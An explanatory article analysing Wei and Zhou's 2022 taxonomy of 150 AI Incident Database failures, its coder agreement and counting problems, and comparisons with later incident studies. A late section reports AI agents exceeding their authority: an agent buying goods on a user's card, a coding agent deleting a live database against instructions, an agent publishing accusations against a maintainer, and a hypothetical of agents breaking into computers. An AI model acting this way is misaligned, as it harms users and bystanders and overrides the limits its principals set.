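# Wei and Zhou's study of ethical issues in the AI Incident Database

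## What did Wei and Zhou study, and how?

In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), Wei and Zhou sorted 150 reported failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems by year, country, area of use and type of ethical problem. Most of the cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public, edited catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. They range from self-driving car crashes and factory robots injuring workers to an automated passport checker in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photo because it classified his eyes as closed. Wei and Zhou wanted to know which failures recur, and whether a record of them could make ethics guidelines for AI easier to apply.

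Mengyi Wei was then a PhD student in cartography and visual analytics at the Technical University of Munich, and Zhixuan (Kyrie) Zhou was a PhD student in information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in June 2022, revised it that August, and presented it in January 2023 at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences (HICSS), an information systems conference. It won a best paper award there in the track on knowledge innovation and entrepreneurial systems, as the Technical University of Munich announced in *Best paper award at the HICSS-56 2023 conference for Mengyi Wei* (2023). The counts and agreement values come from the August 2022 preprint.

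By 2022 governments, companies and professional bodies had published many ethics guidelines, which set out principles such as fairness, transparency and safety for developers to follow. Wei and Zhou thought these guidelines had little effect, probably because they were too vague. For example, an engineer can't learn what to look for in a hiring tool from the principle of fairness alone. Developers also tend not to know how a system will fail until people are using it, and the same failures then happen again elsewhere. Wei and Zhou proposed starting from the failures and working back to the principles.

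The intended reader changed between the preprint and the conference paper. The preprint's abstract ends with the aim of giving AI practitioners "a practical guideline". The abstract of the conference paper, *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, is otherwise the same, but in it Wei and Zhou (2023) offer "a perspective for guideline makers to formulate more operable guidelines". This aim is easier to meet, since a sorted list of failures can inform rule makers without telling a developer what to do. The body of the preprint already addressed both groups, so the change was one of emphasis. Zhou spoke of policy makers when his department, the School of Information Sciences, reported the prize in *Zhou receives HICSS Best Paper Award* (2023). But Li, Deng and Wang still presented the study as a framework for practitioners in *Introduction to HICSS-56 Minitrack on The Technical, Socio-Economic and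 Ethical Aspects*.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies and civil society organisations. In a 2026 talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, he traced its beginnings to a 2018 spreadsheet. Several people who had been keeping their own lists of AI failures contributed them to the first collection, according to the Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation, now runs the project, with McGregor as executive director, according to the database's *About* page.

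McGregor modeled the database mainly on commercial aviation's shared records of past accidents. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021), he argued that air travel owes much of its safety to these records, and cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI developers had no such records, and companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. With a database, a product manager planning a recommendation system for children could learn that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent the same failure.

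The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to evidence, because aviation records draw on flight data and expert investigations, while McGregor built his database from articles in the popular, trade and academic press. Such articles can often show that something went wrong but not why.

Aviation also separates accidents, which involve deaths or substantial damage, from incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises. For example, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them. The AI database calls both incidents. McGregor's original definition of an AI incident covered any case where an AI system had "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". In November 2022, after Wei and Zhou's preprint had appeared, McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed a more cautious definition in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*: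 an event of alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. They classed risks that had not yet led to any known harm separately, as issues.

The word "alleged" matters when counting entries because the database's editors do not rule on whether each claim is true, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A count of incidents is therefore a count of published allegations, some of which are disputed.

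Anyone can submit a report, which the database defines as a single source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An editor adds the report to the existing entry for that event or, if there is none and the event qualifies, opens a new entry with its own number, date and short description. One entry can hold many reports. McGregor gave the example of incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which had 18. An early notice, *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, gave a total of 1,174 articles on 77 incidents. By November 2022 the database held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, and McGregor and colleagues noted that most reports came from the popular press.

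Under the current rules, a source must describe a specific event, and the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A collision involving an automated driving system counts as an incident, but editors file a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack as an issue. Atherton and McGregor published this version of the rules in October 2026, four years after Wei and Zhou did their work. The editors have always expected the criteria to develop as cases come in, which the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page calls an adaptive approach.

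### Choosing and sorting the incidents

Wei and Zhou collected incidents "mainly" from the AI Incident Database and chose 150 "with detailed information". They do not say in the preprint how much detail was enough, how many incidents they excluded, or which other sources they used. The incidents date from 2010 to 2021.

The paper numbers its cases differently from the database. Its incident 3, for example, is about the monitoring of Starbucks employees, while the database uses that number for the Boeing crashes. Wei and Zhou provide no key linking the two sets of numbers, so another researcher could not reassemble the same 150 cases. To check a particular classification, a researcher would have to work out from the description which database entry it refers to.

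Wei and Zhou recorded four attributes for each incident: when it happened, where it happened, the application area (the kind of AI use involved, such as autonomous driving) and the ethical issue (what went wrong, such as racial discrimination). Time and place are mostly matters of fact, though Wei and Zhou needed a "global" category for failures not tied to one country, such as gender bias in widely used language-processing techniques. The other two attributes require judgement and make up the paper's taxonomy, which has 13 application areas and eight ethical issues. An incident can have more than one label, since a chatbot may both discriminate by gender and leak private data.

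Wei and Zhou developed their categories through content analysis, a method in which people read texts and assign them to categories that can be counted. They used the conventional form, in which researchers develop the categories as they read, because they had little earlier research to build on. Starting from the principles in existing guidelines would have left no category for failures that those principles don't cover, and would have made any later comparison between incidents and guidelines partly circular. However, the categories they developed depend on which 150 incidents they happened to read and what two readers noticed in them.

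Wei and Zhou write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first taxonomy of real-world AI ethics issues. That is true at most in a narrow sense, because McGregor had announced the database's own taxonomy a year earlier in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021).

Wei and Zhou coded the incidents independently, met regularly to refine the coding, and measured their agreement. Where they still disagreed, they used the first author's coding in the published results rather than settling the case by discussion or asking a third reader.

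### How far the two coders agreed

A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when a category is rare. If only a handful of the 150 incidents concern education, two people who answer "no" almost every time will agree on nearly everything, whether or not they recognise the same cases. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure in content analysis, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

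A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By the usual convention, values of 0.8 or above count as reliable, and values from about 0.67 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

In an invented example of how alpha works, one coder marks 10 of the 150 incidents as AI recruitment, and the other marks only 3 of those 10. They disagree on 7 incidents and agree on 143, or 95%. The observed disagreement is 7 ÷ 150, or 0.0467. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two decisions differ when drawn at random from all 300 (two for each incident). Of these, 13 are "yes" and 287 are "no", so the probability is 2 × 13 × 287 ÷ (300 × 299), or 0.0832. Alpha is 1 − 0.0467 ÷ 0.0832, or about 0.44. If the same seven disagreements had concerned a category that fits about half of all incidents, alpha would have been about 0.91.

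Wei and Zhou report a separate alpha for each of their 21 categories, with an average of 0.94. Twelve of the values are exactly 1, among them those for autonomous driving, privacy and racial discrimination. These are the other nine:

| Category | Type | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Language/vision models | Application area | 0.98 |
| Gender discrimination | Ethical issue | 0.98 |
| Unethical (illegal) use | Ethical issue | 0.97 |
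| Intelligent recommendation | Application area | 0.96 |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | Ethical issue | 0.94 |
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | Ethical issue | 0.90 |
| Mental health | Ethical issue | 0.86 |
| AI supervision | Application area | 0.79 |
| AI recruitment | Application area | 0.44 |

Both low values arose because the coders disagreed about incidents in which companies let an AI system decide which employees to dismiss. One coder filed these under recruitment, and the other under supervision, the category for software that monitors and evaluates staff. The preprint's text gives the recruitment value as 0.43, but its table gives 0.44.

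The coders may have disagreed about very few cases. In the invented example, if the second coder put the seven disputed incidents under supervision, on top of the 14 that the paper counts there, alpha for supervision would be about 0.77, close to the published 0.79. Wei and Zhou do not publish the second coder's labels, so the true number could be different. A disagreement of this size could still affect the results, because the second coder's count of 21 would move supervision past autonomous driving, which has 17, into third place.

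The high alpha values elsewhere show that the two coders could apply the categories consistently, but they are weaker evidence that other people could, because the coders had devised the categories themselves and met to refine the coding. The coders do not say whether they calculated alpha before or after those meetings. A stricter test would have someone who had not helped devise the categories apply them from written definitions. The perfect scores for games, smart homes and education are also based on only two incidents each. If one coder had missed one of the two, alpha would have dropped from 1 to about 0.66.

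Agreement between coders doesn't show that the categories are the right ones. For example, Wei and Zhou count Elon Musk's admission that robots had slowed Tesla's production as an ethical issue, under "inappropriate use (bad performance)". Two coders could consistently agree on that label, and someone else could still object that a slow production line is an engineering problem rather than an ethical one. Wei and Zhou also file Amazon's lower sales rankings for books with gay themes under gender discrimination, though another researcher might have made sexual orientation a separate category.

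## Which failures recur, and in which uses of AI?

The most common problem among the 150 incidents is AI that simply worked badly, with 48 cases. Racial discrimination follows with 38 and threats to physical safety with 32. Among the uses of AI, robots account for the most incidents, with 31, ahead of language and vision models with 27 and self-driving cars with 17. Wei and Zhou chose these categories, and other reasonable choices could change which problem and which use come first.

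### The 13 application areas

The area with the most incidents is "intelligent service robots" (31), which ranges from factory machines to chatbots. Language/vision models, which interpret text or images, account for 27 incidents. In one, a Facebook model labeled a video of Black men "primates". The 17 autonomous driving incidents are mostly traffic accidents, and Wei and Zhou cite cars developed by Tesla, Uber and Apple.

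Intelligent recommendation, identity authentication and AI supervision have 14 incidents each. Intelligent recommendation covers search results, shopping rankings and pricing. In one pricing case, the Chinese travel app Ctrip offered users the same products at different prices depending on their profiles. Identity authentication means using face recognition to confirm who someone is. Twins and computer-generated 3D faces could fool the iPhone's face recognition. Three of the four cases Wei and Zhou cite under AI supervision concern Amazon's monitoring of its staff.

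Healthcare and recruitment have 10 incidents each, predictive policing (software that forecasts crimes or offenders) has five, and finance has four. Games, smart homes and education have two each. One more incident could change the order at this end of the list.

These counts add up to 152, so one or two incidents must have more than one area label. Wei and Zhou calculate their percentages from that total, which puts robots at 20.4%. Dividing by the 150 incidents instead gives 20.7%, a small difference.

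It matters more which incidents Wei and Zhou put in the largest area. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) follows an international standard that defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that can move, handle or position things with some autonomy. A chatbot has no moving parts, so it is not a robot by this definition. The standard also distinguishes industrial robots, such as the multi-jointed arms on assembly lines, from service robots, which perform useful tasks for people or equipment. The distinction is not strict, because some service robots work in factories.

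Wei and Zhou count only four more incidents for robots than for language/vision models, and three of their examples of robot incidents involve chatbots. Those three arguably belong under language/vision models. Moving them would put that area ahead by 30 to 28, assuming none is already counted in both. Wei and Zhou do not say how many other chatbot incidents the robot category contains.

The grouping also makes the result harder to use, because a developer who learns only that service robots top the list can't tell which dangers to plan for. A factory robot that injures workers needs better guards and emergency stops, while a chatbot that insults people needs different training data or output filters. The AI Incident Database's *Robot in Chinese Shopping Mall Fell off the Escalator, Knocking down Passengers* describes another kind of failure, in which a guide robot in Fuzhou reportedly walked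 to an escalator by itself in December 2020 and fell.

### The eight ethical issues

Wei and Zhou sorted what went wrong into eight issues. The last column below, the share of incidents, is a recalculation from their counts.

| Ethical issue | What it covers | Example | Incidents | Share of 186 labels | Share of 150 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | AI that falls short of expectations, sometimes with serious consequences | Robots slowed Tesla's car production | 48 | 25.8% | 32.0% |
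| Racial discrimination | Bias, stereotyping or unequal treatment based on skin colour, race or ethnic origin | Predictive policing software leaned toward identifying Black teenagers as criminals | 38 | 20.4% | 25.3% |
| Physical safety | Risks to people's health and safety | Factory robots injured workers | 32 | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | Unfair automatic scoring or assessment of people | An opaque system rated teachers "unsatisfactory" | 22 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
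| Gender discrimination | Prejudice or discrimination based on sex or gender | CV-screening tools gave women a lower pass rate | 19 | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Privacy | Use of personal information in violation of data protection rights | Software monitored students during remote exams | 12 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Unethical (illegal) use | Misuse of AI, often by adversaries | Researchers made fake videos of Barack Obama | 11 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
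| Mental health | Emotional, psychological or social harm | A Reddit bot based on the language model GPT-3 deceived users | 4 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The eight counts add up to 186 because an incident can have several issues. Wei and Zhou divide by that sum, so their figure for bad performance is 25.8% (48 ÷ 186). As a share of the 150 incidents, it is 32% (48 ÷ 150). They introduce the lower figure with the words "Among the 150 incidents", so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of incidents. The order of the issues is the same either way, but the incident shares add up to 124%.

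If every incident has at least one issue, 36 of the 186 labels are additional ones, so at most 36 incidents have more than one issue and at least 114 have exactly one. That is a high number, given how many issues a single AI failure can raise.

Wei and Zhou use the University of Illinois' exam-proctoring software to illustrate privacy problems. According to the AI Incident Database's *University of Illinois' Proctorio Remote-Proctoring Deployment Reportedly Raised Student Rights Concerns*, students and faculty also complained that the software created barriers to access, made students more anxious about tests, and could flag students when it failed to detect their faces, a particular concern for students of colour. The preprint also describes the university as the developer, but a company called Proctorio developed the software and the university deployed it. This matters for preventing a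 repeat because a university can drop a product, as Illinois later did, but only the developer can readily fix its face detection.

### Bad performance as a category

Most of the other categories are harms to people, such as injury or loss of privacy. Bad performance is a shortfall in the system, which may cause such a harm or may only disappoint the owner. In the Tesla case, production of the Model 3 fell 500 cars a week short of a target of 2,500, and Tesla had to borrow Panasonic employees to help assemble batteries by hand. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Poor Performance of Tesla Factory Robots*, lists Tesla as the system's developer and deployer and also as the party harmed.

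The category also combines two causes. Wei and Zhou write that the technology may fall short of what its developers expected, or that users may not know how to use it properly. The count of 48 does not separate these causes, although the first calls for better engineering and the second for better training or instructions.

The driving incidents show how much the count for bad performance depends on when the coders chose to apply that label. The 17 incidents have 14 labels for physical safety, four for bad performance and no others. If each incident has at least one label, exactly one has both. It is probably the case of a Tesla that mistook red lettering for a traffic light, which Wei and Zhou cite under both headings. The other 13 physical safety cases are not labelled as bad performance, although a self-driving car that crashes has usually performed badly. If all 17 driving incidents had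 the label, the total for bad performance would be 61 instead of 48. The coders may have kept the label mainly for failures with no more specific harm, but the preprint gives no such rule.

One remedy is to record causes and consequences separately, as *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) and MIT's *incident timeline* do. A crash could then count once as a technical failure and once as an injury, without the two being ranked against each other. Even so, MIT's list of risks includes lack of capability alongside harms such as fraud, so Wei and Zhou are not alone in mixing causes with consequences.

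### Race and gender discrimination together

Wei and Zhou describe gender discrimination as similar to racial discrimination but count the two separately. The two categories have 57 labels together, nine more than bad performance. An incident with both labels should count only once in a joint category, but the preprint does not give the number of such incidents.

Discrimination ranks first or second among the failures, depending on how many incidents have both discrimination labels. If eight or fewer do, it comes first, with at least 49 incidents. If nine do, it ties with bad performance at 48, and if more do, it comes second. It can't rank lower, because racial discrimination alone has 38 incidents and physical safety has 32.

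If the two labels were unrelated, about five incidents would have both (38 × 19 ÷ 150 = 4.8), and discrimination would be the most common problem. But incidents with one label may well be more likely to have the other. For example, Google's Natural Language API, a tool that software developers use to analyse text, gave racist, homophobic and antisemitic assessments of sentiment, and Wei and Zhou's gender category includes discrimination against gay people. Discrimination may therefore be the most common problem in the sample, but the published counts aren't enough to tell.

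Separating race and gender is also useful because a developer has to test for each, and a system may pass one test and fail the other. But splitting one kind of harm into two categories makes each rank lower than the combined category would.

### Doubtful cases of illegal use

The 11 incidents of "unethical (illegal) use" are hard to interpret as a group. Wei and Zhou associate the category mainly with adversaries who use AI for their own ends, but the examples fit this description poorly. One example is the Obama videos, which researchers made. In two others, YouTube recommended inappropriate content to children and Amazon recommended products linked to suicide, and the companies' own systems were at least partly at fault. The Amazon case also appears under mental health.

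A fourth example may not involve AI at all. According to the preprint, programmers created a Decentralized Autonomous Organization on the Ethereum blockchain to steal 3.7 million Ether, a digital currency, worth $70 million. But according to the AI Incident Database's entry, *The DAO Hack*, the organisation was an existing investment fund, and an attacker stole the money by exploiting a flaw in it. The entry includes a note that it is unclear whether the fund involved any AI system. The category has only 11 incidents, so a few such cases make a noticeable difference.

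### Which issues occur in which areas

Wei and Zhou break down the issues for four application areas, giving each issue as a percentage of the area's labels. These percentages imply how many labels each area has. For robots, the 19 labels for bad performance are 48.7% of the labels, so there are 39 in total. The percentages below are shares of incidents instead.

| Application area | Incidents | Issue labels | Most common issues, with share of the area's incidents |
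|---|---|---|---|
| Service robots | 31 | 39 | Bad performance 19 (61%), physical safety 8 (26%) |
| Language/vision models | 27 | 32 | Bad performance 10 (37%), racial discrimination 10 (37%), gender discrimination 7 (26%) |
| Autonomous driving | 17 | 18 | Physical safety 14 (82%), bad performance 4 (24%) |
| Intelligent recommendation | 14 | 19 | Racial discrimination 5 (36%), bad performance 3 (21%), unethical (illegal) use 3 (21%) |

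Robots failed to achieve the expected results in 19 of the 31 robot incidents, or 61%. The preprint says this happened in "nearly half of the incidents", but its figure of 48.7% is a share of labels.

Robots and self-driving cars account for about two-thirds of the physical safety cases, and robots alone account for 19 of the 48 cases of bad performance.

Racial discrimination is spread more widely across uses of AI. Language/vision models and recommendation account for at most 15 of its 38 cases, and driving accounts for none. Robots account for at most eight, because physical safety, the second most common issue in that area, has eight cases. At least 15 cases must therefore come from the nine areas for which the preprint gives no breakdown.

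Some incidents of the study's second most common issue are probably in identity authentication, where Wei and Zhou say that racism and sexism are common. They analysed what they call the top four areas, but identity authentication and AI supervision have 14 incidents each, the same as recommendation, which is one of the four. Breakdowns for these two areas would have helped to show where the issue occurs.

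Incidents that share an area of use and an ethical issue can still involve unrelated faults. In recommendation, for example, Google Images showed antisemitic pictures to people who searched for "Jewish baby stroller", because antisemitic groups had tagged the pictures with those words and the algorithm learned the link. Facebook repeatedly misidentified and blocked adaptive fashion products. Google would have needed to protect its data from deliberate manipulation, while Facebook would have needed to recognise products more accurately.

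The examples also show the same failure recurring in the same use of AI. Wei and Zhou cite three incidents in which recruitment software gave women a lower pass rate, and several in which robots injured factory workers. A company that plans to buy a CV-screening tool can therefore compare the tool's pass rates for men and women before using it.

### Years and countries

The number of incidents per year rose gradually from 2010 to a peak in 2016, fell until 2019, and reached its highest point in 2020. Wei and Zhou suggest that the first peak may reflect the rapid development of AI at the time, and mention the victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. They connect the later rise with public debate about AI ethics. They test neither conjecture. More AI in use could cause more failures, but more debate could also lead journalists to report a larger share of them, and yearly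 counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

The United States, China and the United Kingdom account for 89 of the 150 incidents (59%), and for 81% of the 110 incidents tied to a particular country. The other 40 are "global". Wei and Zhou point out that most AI companies are in these three countries, which is a plausible explanation. But they don't compare the counts with the number of AI systems in use, so the figures don't show that AI fails more often there than elsewhere.

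Wei and Zhou take the 40 global incidents as a sign that AI failures are universal. But the AI Incident Database entry on gender bias in language processing, for example, concerns a demonstration by researchers from Boston University and Microsoft Research. In this case, "global" describes how widely people use a technique and gives little indication of where it harmed anyone.

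## Do the patterns hold beyond these 150 incidents?

Some of the patterns hold. Researchers who later studied other collections of incidents also found discrimination in many uses of AI and safety problems in only some. The ranking of the issues is less dependable because it changes with the categories used and the source of the cases. Neither Wei and Zhou's study nor any of the later ones shows how often a given kind of AI fails.

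### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The number of recorded incidents for a kind of AI depends on how much people use it, how often it fails, and how many of the failures end up in the database:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

The database gives only the result of this multiplication. In the invented example below, face recognition for identity checks has four times as many recorded incidents as CV-screening software, but it fails far less often.

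| | Face recognition | CV screening |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 5 |
| Uses | 200 million | 5 million |
| Recorded incidents per million uses | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of failures recorded | 10% | 1% |
| Failures per million uses | 1 | 100 |

If CV screening had ten times as many recorded incidents per use as identity authentication, its true failure rate could be a hundred times as high, because a smaller share of its failures may come to light. That is plausible, since rejected applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down. Wei and Zhou's sample has 14 identity authentication incidents and 10 recruitment incidents, but the database has no figures for how often each kind of system is used or what share of its failures is reported.

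A failure usually becomes an entry only if someone notices it, someone else publishes an account of it, and a contributor sends that account to the database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who include editors of the database, thank 96 named contributors for more than 3,300 reports. Companies seldom disclose their own failures. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, University of Waterloo researchers traced who first disclosed 202 incidents. AI developers and the organisations using AI each accounted for less than 5% of the disclosures.

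Databases that cover the same ground can also contain different incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository, a public catalogue of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. They found 16 incidents with the word "agent" in the title in the first and 20 in the second, but only six in both. The true overlap may be larger, since one catalogue could list an event under a title without that word. Even so, a researcher who uses only one of them is likely to miss many published cases.

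Editors must also decide what counts as one incident. The database has a single entry for the Dutch scandal in which authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Many car crashes have their own entries, although one entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal Tesla accidents. Autonomous driving can therefore accumulate many entries, while a benefits or hiring system that harms thousands of people may have only one.

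Slow and private harms are especially likely to go unrecorded, as Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They use "prevalent" to mean frequent in their collection, not frequent among children who use AI. The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualisation, with 316 cases, many involving AI-generated images. Such images lead to police investigations and news stories, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event that anyone would report. The same bias may help explain why mental health comes last among Wei and Zhou's eight issues.

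Important facts may be missing even for recorded incidents. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts unavailable to the editors, such as a company's internal data, from facts that nobody can recover, for example because the logs no longer exist. Sometimes it is also impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. One taxonomy that researchers apply to the database therefore marks each technical cause as known or potential. Wei and Zhou's labels do not make this distinction, so well-documented and doubtful cases count equally.

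### Incident numbers that do not match

Researchers who want to check Wei and Zhou's labels can't rely on the paper's incident numbers to find the cases in the database. The racist and homophobic assessments by Google's text-analysis tool are incident 16 in the paper but 14 in the database, and Facebook's "primates" label is incident 134 in the paper but 113 in the database. The gap varies, so subtracting a fixed number doesn't work either. Searching by company and event is safer, because a search by number may bring up an unrelated case.

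### The same database with different categories

*A unified ontological and explainable framework for decoding AI risks* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which Wei co-wrote, analyses all 496 incidents that the AI Incident Database held when the work began. Most of the original 150 are probably among them, so the study is not an independent check, but it is useful because it applies different categories to much of the same material.

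Three coders assessed each incident for several kinds of harm and rated the severity on a five-point scale. The table compares their results with the closest matching issues in Wei and Zhou's study, as shares of incidents. Discrimination has a range in the first column because the overlap between the race and gender labels is unknown.

| Harm | Wei and Zhou | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 21% | 22% |
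| Discrimination | 25–38% | About 30% |
| Privacy | 8% | About 20% |
| Psychological | 3% | 51% |
| Economic | No category | 38% |

The figures for physical harm and discrimination agree well, but those for psychological harm are so far apart that the newer incidents can hardly account for the difference. The cause is probably a difference in labelling. In one of the 496 cases, a Google image search for "CEO" returned 11 rows of men before the first woman, who was a Barbie doll. The coders recorded both a violation of equal rights and psychological harm, reasoning that such results can affect how women see themselves. Wei and Zhou would probably have labelled the case only as gender discrimination, since most of their incidents have a single issue. The low rank of mental health in their study therefore depends partly on how readily they added a second label.

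News reports can affect the labels too. Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which incidents involved physical harm, and found that incidents with a human rights violation were less likely to involve it. They suggest that journalists who cover an injury tend to leave out questions of rights. If so, some incidents lack a label because the reporter did not mention the problem.

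The United States, China and the United Kingdom again had the most incidents, followed by India. This matches Wei and Zhou's result but adds little support for it, because the cases come from the same database. The leading technologies differed. Recognition algorithms, evaluation algorithms, self-driving systems, content moderation and conversational programs together made up 64% of the total. Robots, which top Wei and Zhou's list, are not among these five, and chatbots have their own category.

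Wei and Zhou named the database's limited size and variety as a weakness of their study and suggested collecting more cases from news and social media. Wei later studied how people discussed AI ethics on Twitter, which is one way to follow up that suggestion, though tweets are better evidence of people's concerns about AI than of actual incidents.

### Studies based on other sources

The best independent support comes from *A sector-based approach to AI ethics* (Burema, Debowski-Weimann and colleagues, 2023), which used different cases and coders. The study analysed media reports on 125 incidents from the AIAAIC repository in five sectors: police, healthcare, education, politics and the car industry. Problems with bias, reliability, transparency, privacy and security occurred across sectors, while safety and misinformation problems were limited to certain sectors. Wei and Zhou's counts show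 a similar contrast: racial discrimination occurred in many application areas, while most threats to physical safety came from robots and cars.

Burema and colleagues also found that the same issue can mean different things and have different consequences across sectors, which a single count for "privacy" or "racial discrimination" doesn't show. Because Burema and colleagues chose their five sectors in advance, their results can't confirm Wei and Zhou's ranking of application areas.

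Two other studies sorted incidents by what caused them as well as by what happened. The Waterloo researchers behind *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* took their 202 cases from AIAAIC reports for 2023 and 2024. They identified 13 types of incident and assigned each type to one of four stages in the life of an AI system. Some incidents belong to more than one stage:

| Stage | Example | Incidents | Share of 202 |
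|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A social media platform trained AI on user profiles without proper consent | 29 | 14% |
| Deployment | Hackers obtained job applicants' data from a hiring chatbot | 62 | 31% |
| Application | Students made fake nude images of classmates | 124 | 61% |
| User communication | A software company's new terms were vague about using customers' work for AI | 10 | 5% |

The most common type was fake content, including impersonation and sexual images made without consent. Organisations' decisions and practices helped cause 117 incidents (58%), and people's misuse or misunderstanding of AI helped cause 69 (34%). Technical faults contributed to only 25 (12%).

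These percentages depend on how the researchers selected the cases. They started with 622 reports and kept the 210 that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, then added later reports and removed unsuitable ones. As a check, they read 20 reports without those labels and found that 12 also met their definitions. If the 20 were typical, about 250 of the 412 reports they had set aside would have qualified, more than they analysed. The 12 showed familiar patterns, which suggests that the list of types is fairly complete, but including the missing cases could have changed the percentages.

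Jiao and colleagues reached a similar result about causes with a different set of incidents. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from an OECD monitor that automatically scans 150,000 news sources, and only 47 came from the AI Incident Database. The coders gave each incident one main failure. They attributed 779 incidents (59%) to how people or organisations had deployed or governed the system, 297 (22%) to misuse, 196 (15%) to a technical failure of the model, and 59 (4%) to the handling of data. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders, was 0.67 for these labels, so Jiao and colleagues treat the breakdown as provisional.

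Both studies appear to contradict Wei and Zhou, who found bad performance to be the most common issue, in 32% of incidents. The difference is partly due to the samples. Robots account for 19 of Wei and Zhou's 48 cases of bad performance, and factory robots are unlikely to appear often in a collection about privacy and ethics or about children.

Jiao and colleagues also use different categories from Wei and Zhou, who have none for a company that puts a working system in an unsuitable place. In 2023, for example, Snap added a chatbot to Snapchat, which many minors use, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues classify this mainly as a violation of what people expect in that setting rather than as a defect in the model. Under Wei and Zhou's scheme, it could count as bad performance or as illegal use, the category where they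 put YouTube's inappropriate recommendations to children.

Deliberate misuse is more prominent in the newer collections. Wei and Zhou found 11 cases of illegal use (7%), and their sample ends in 2021, before tools for generating realistic text and images became widely available. Jiao and colleagues found a sharp rise in malicious use from the early 2020s. Misuse has therefore probably increased, but the collections follow different rules, so comparing them can't establish by how much.

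### Do the eight issues fit newer cases?

The AI Incident Database had more than 300 incidents in November 2022 and 1,505 on 17 June 2026, when Wang and colleagues downloaded it. Wei and Zhou's sample included at most a tenth of those 1,505 incidents. More use of AI, more press attention and more work by contributors could all have added to the growth.

Some newer cases fit the eight issues well. The suicide of a 14-year-old after months of conversation with a companion chatbot would go under mental health. Others fit only in part. At a school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. "Bad performance" covers the mistake, but none of the eight issues covers the loss of liberty. None covers sexual harm either, though sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up a third of the incidents that Jiao and colleagues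 collected. Students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. This was plainly misuse, but the label "illegal use" would group it with financial theft.

AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and can take several steps without asking, are harder to fit into Wei and Zhou's patterns. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents involving agents, which they defined broadly enough to include many chatbots. They identified 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could have several. In the most common kind, found in 261 incidents (38%), an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another case, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to change nothing.

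"Bad performance" is the closest of the eight issues for both cases, but it omits the main problem, that the agents exceeded their authority. The egg purchase went through without a technical error. Developers would need to limit agents' spending and access to prevent such incidents, and a more capable model might still cause them.

In another case, a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an AI agent because a machine had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. "Unethical (illegal) use" would be an obvious label if a person had used AI to attack him this way, but Wei and Zhou associate it mainly with adversaries, and the agent's only known task was to contribute code.

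An agent can also harm a stranger without any dispute. While testing what it could do in a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waitlist, then reported that it could not restore the member's place. Suppose agents went further and broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to.

One coder might classify such a break-in as illegal use because of what the agents did, and another as bad performance because the developer failed to contain them. The second choice would put a successful attack in the same category as slow robots in a Tesla factory. The newer categories might not resolve the disagreement either, since Wang and colleagues exclude failures that occur only among agents unless the consequences reach people.

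A separate field for who started the harmful act would let coders record a break-in of this kind as unauthorised access by AI agents without having to name a human adversary. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* explains that a framework by Slattery and colleagues already records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, and whether the act was intentional.

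## Can incident records make AI rules more usable?

Incident records can make rules more usable, but mainly when someone has worked out why the failures happened. A rule writer can learn from Wei and Zhou's labels which problems keep occurring, such as dangers from self-driving cars, but little about their causes or remedies. Later researchers have recorded more about both, and new laws require some companies to report serious failures to the authorities.

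### The argument

Wei and Zhou argue in three steps:

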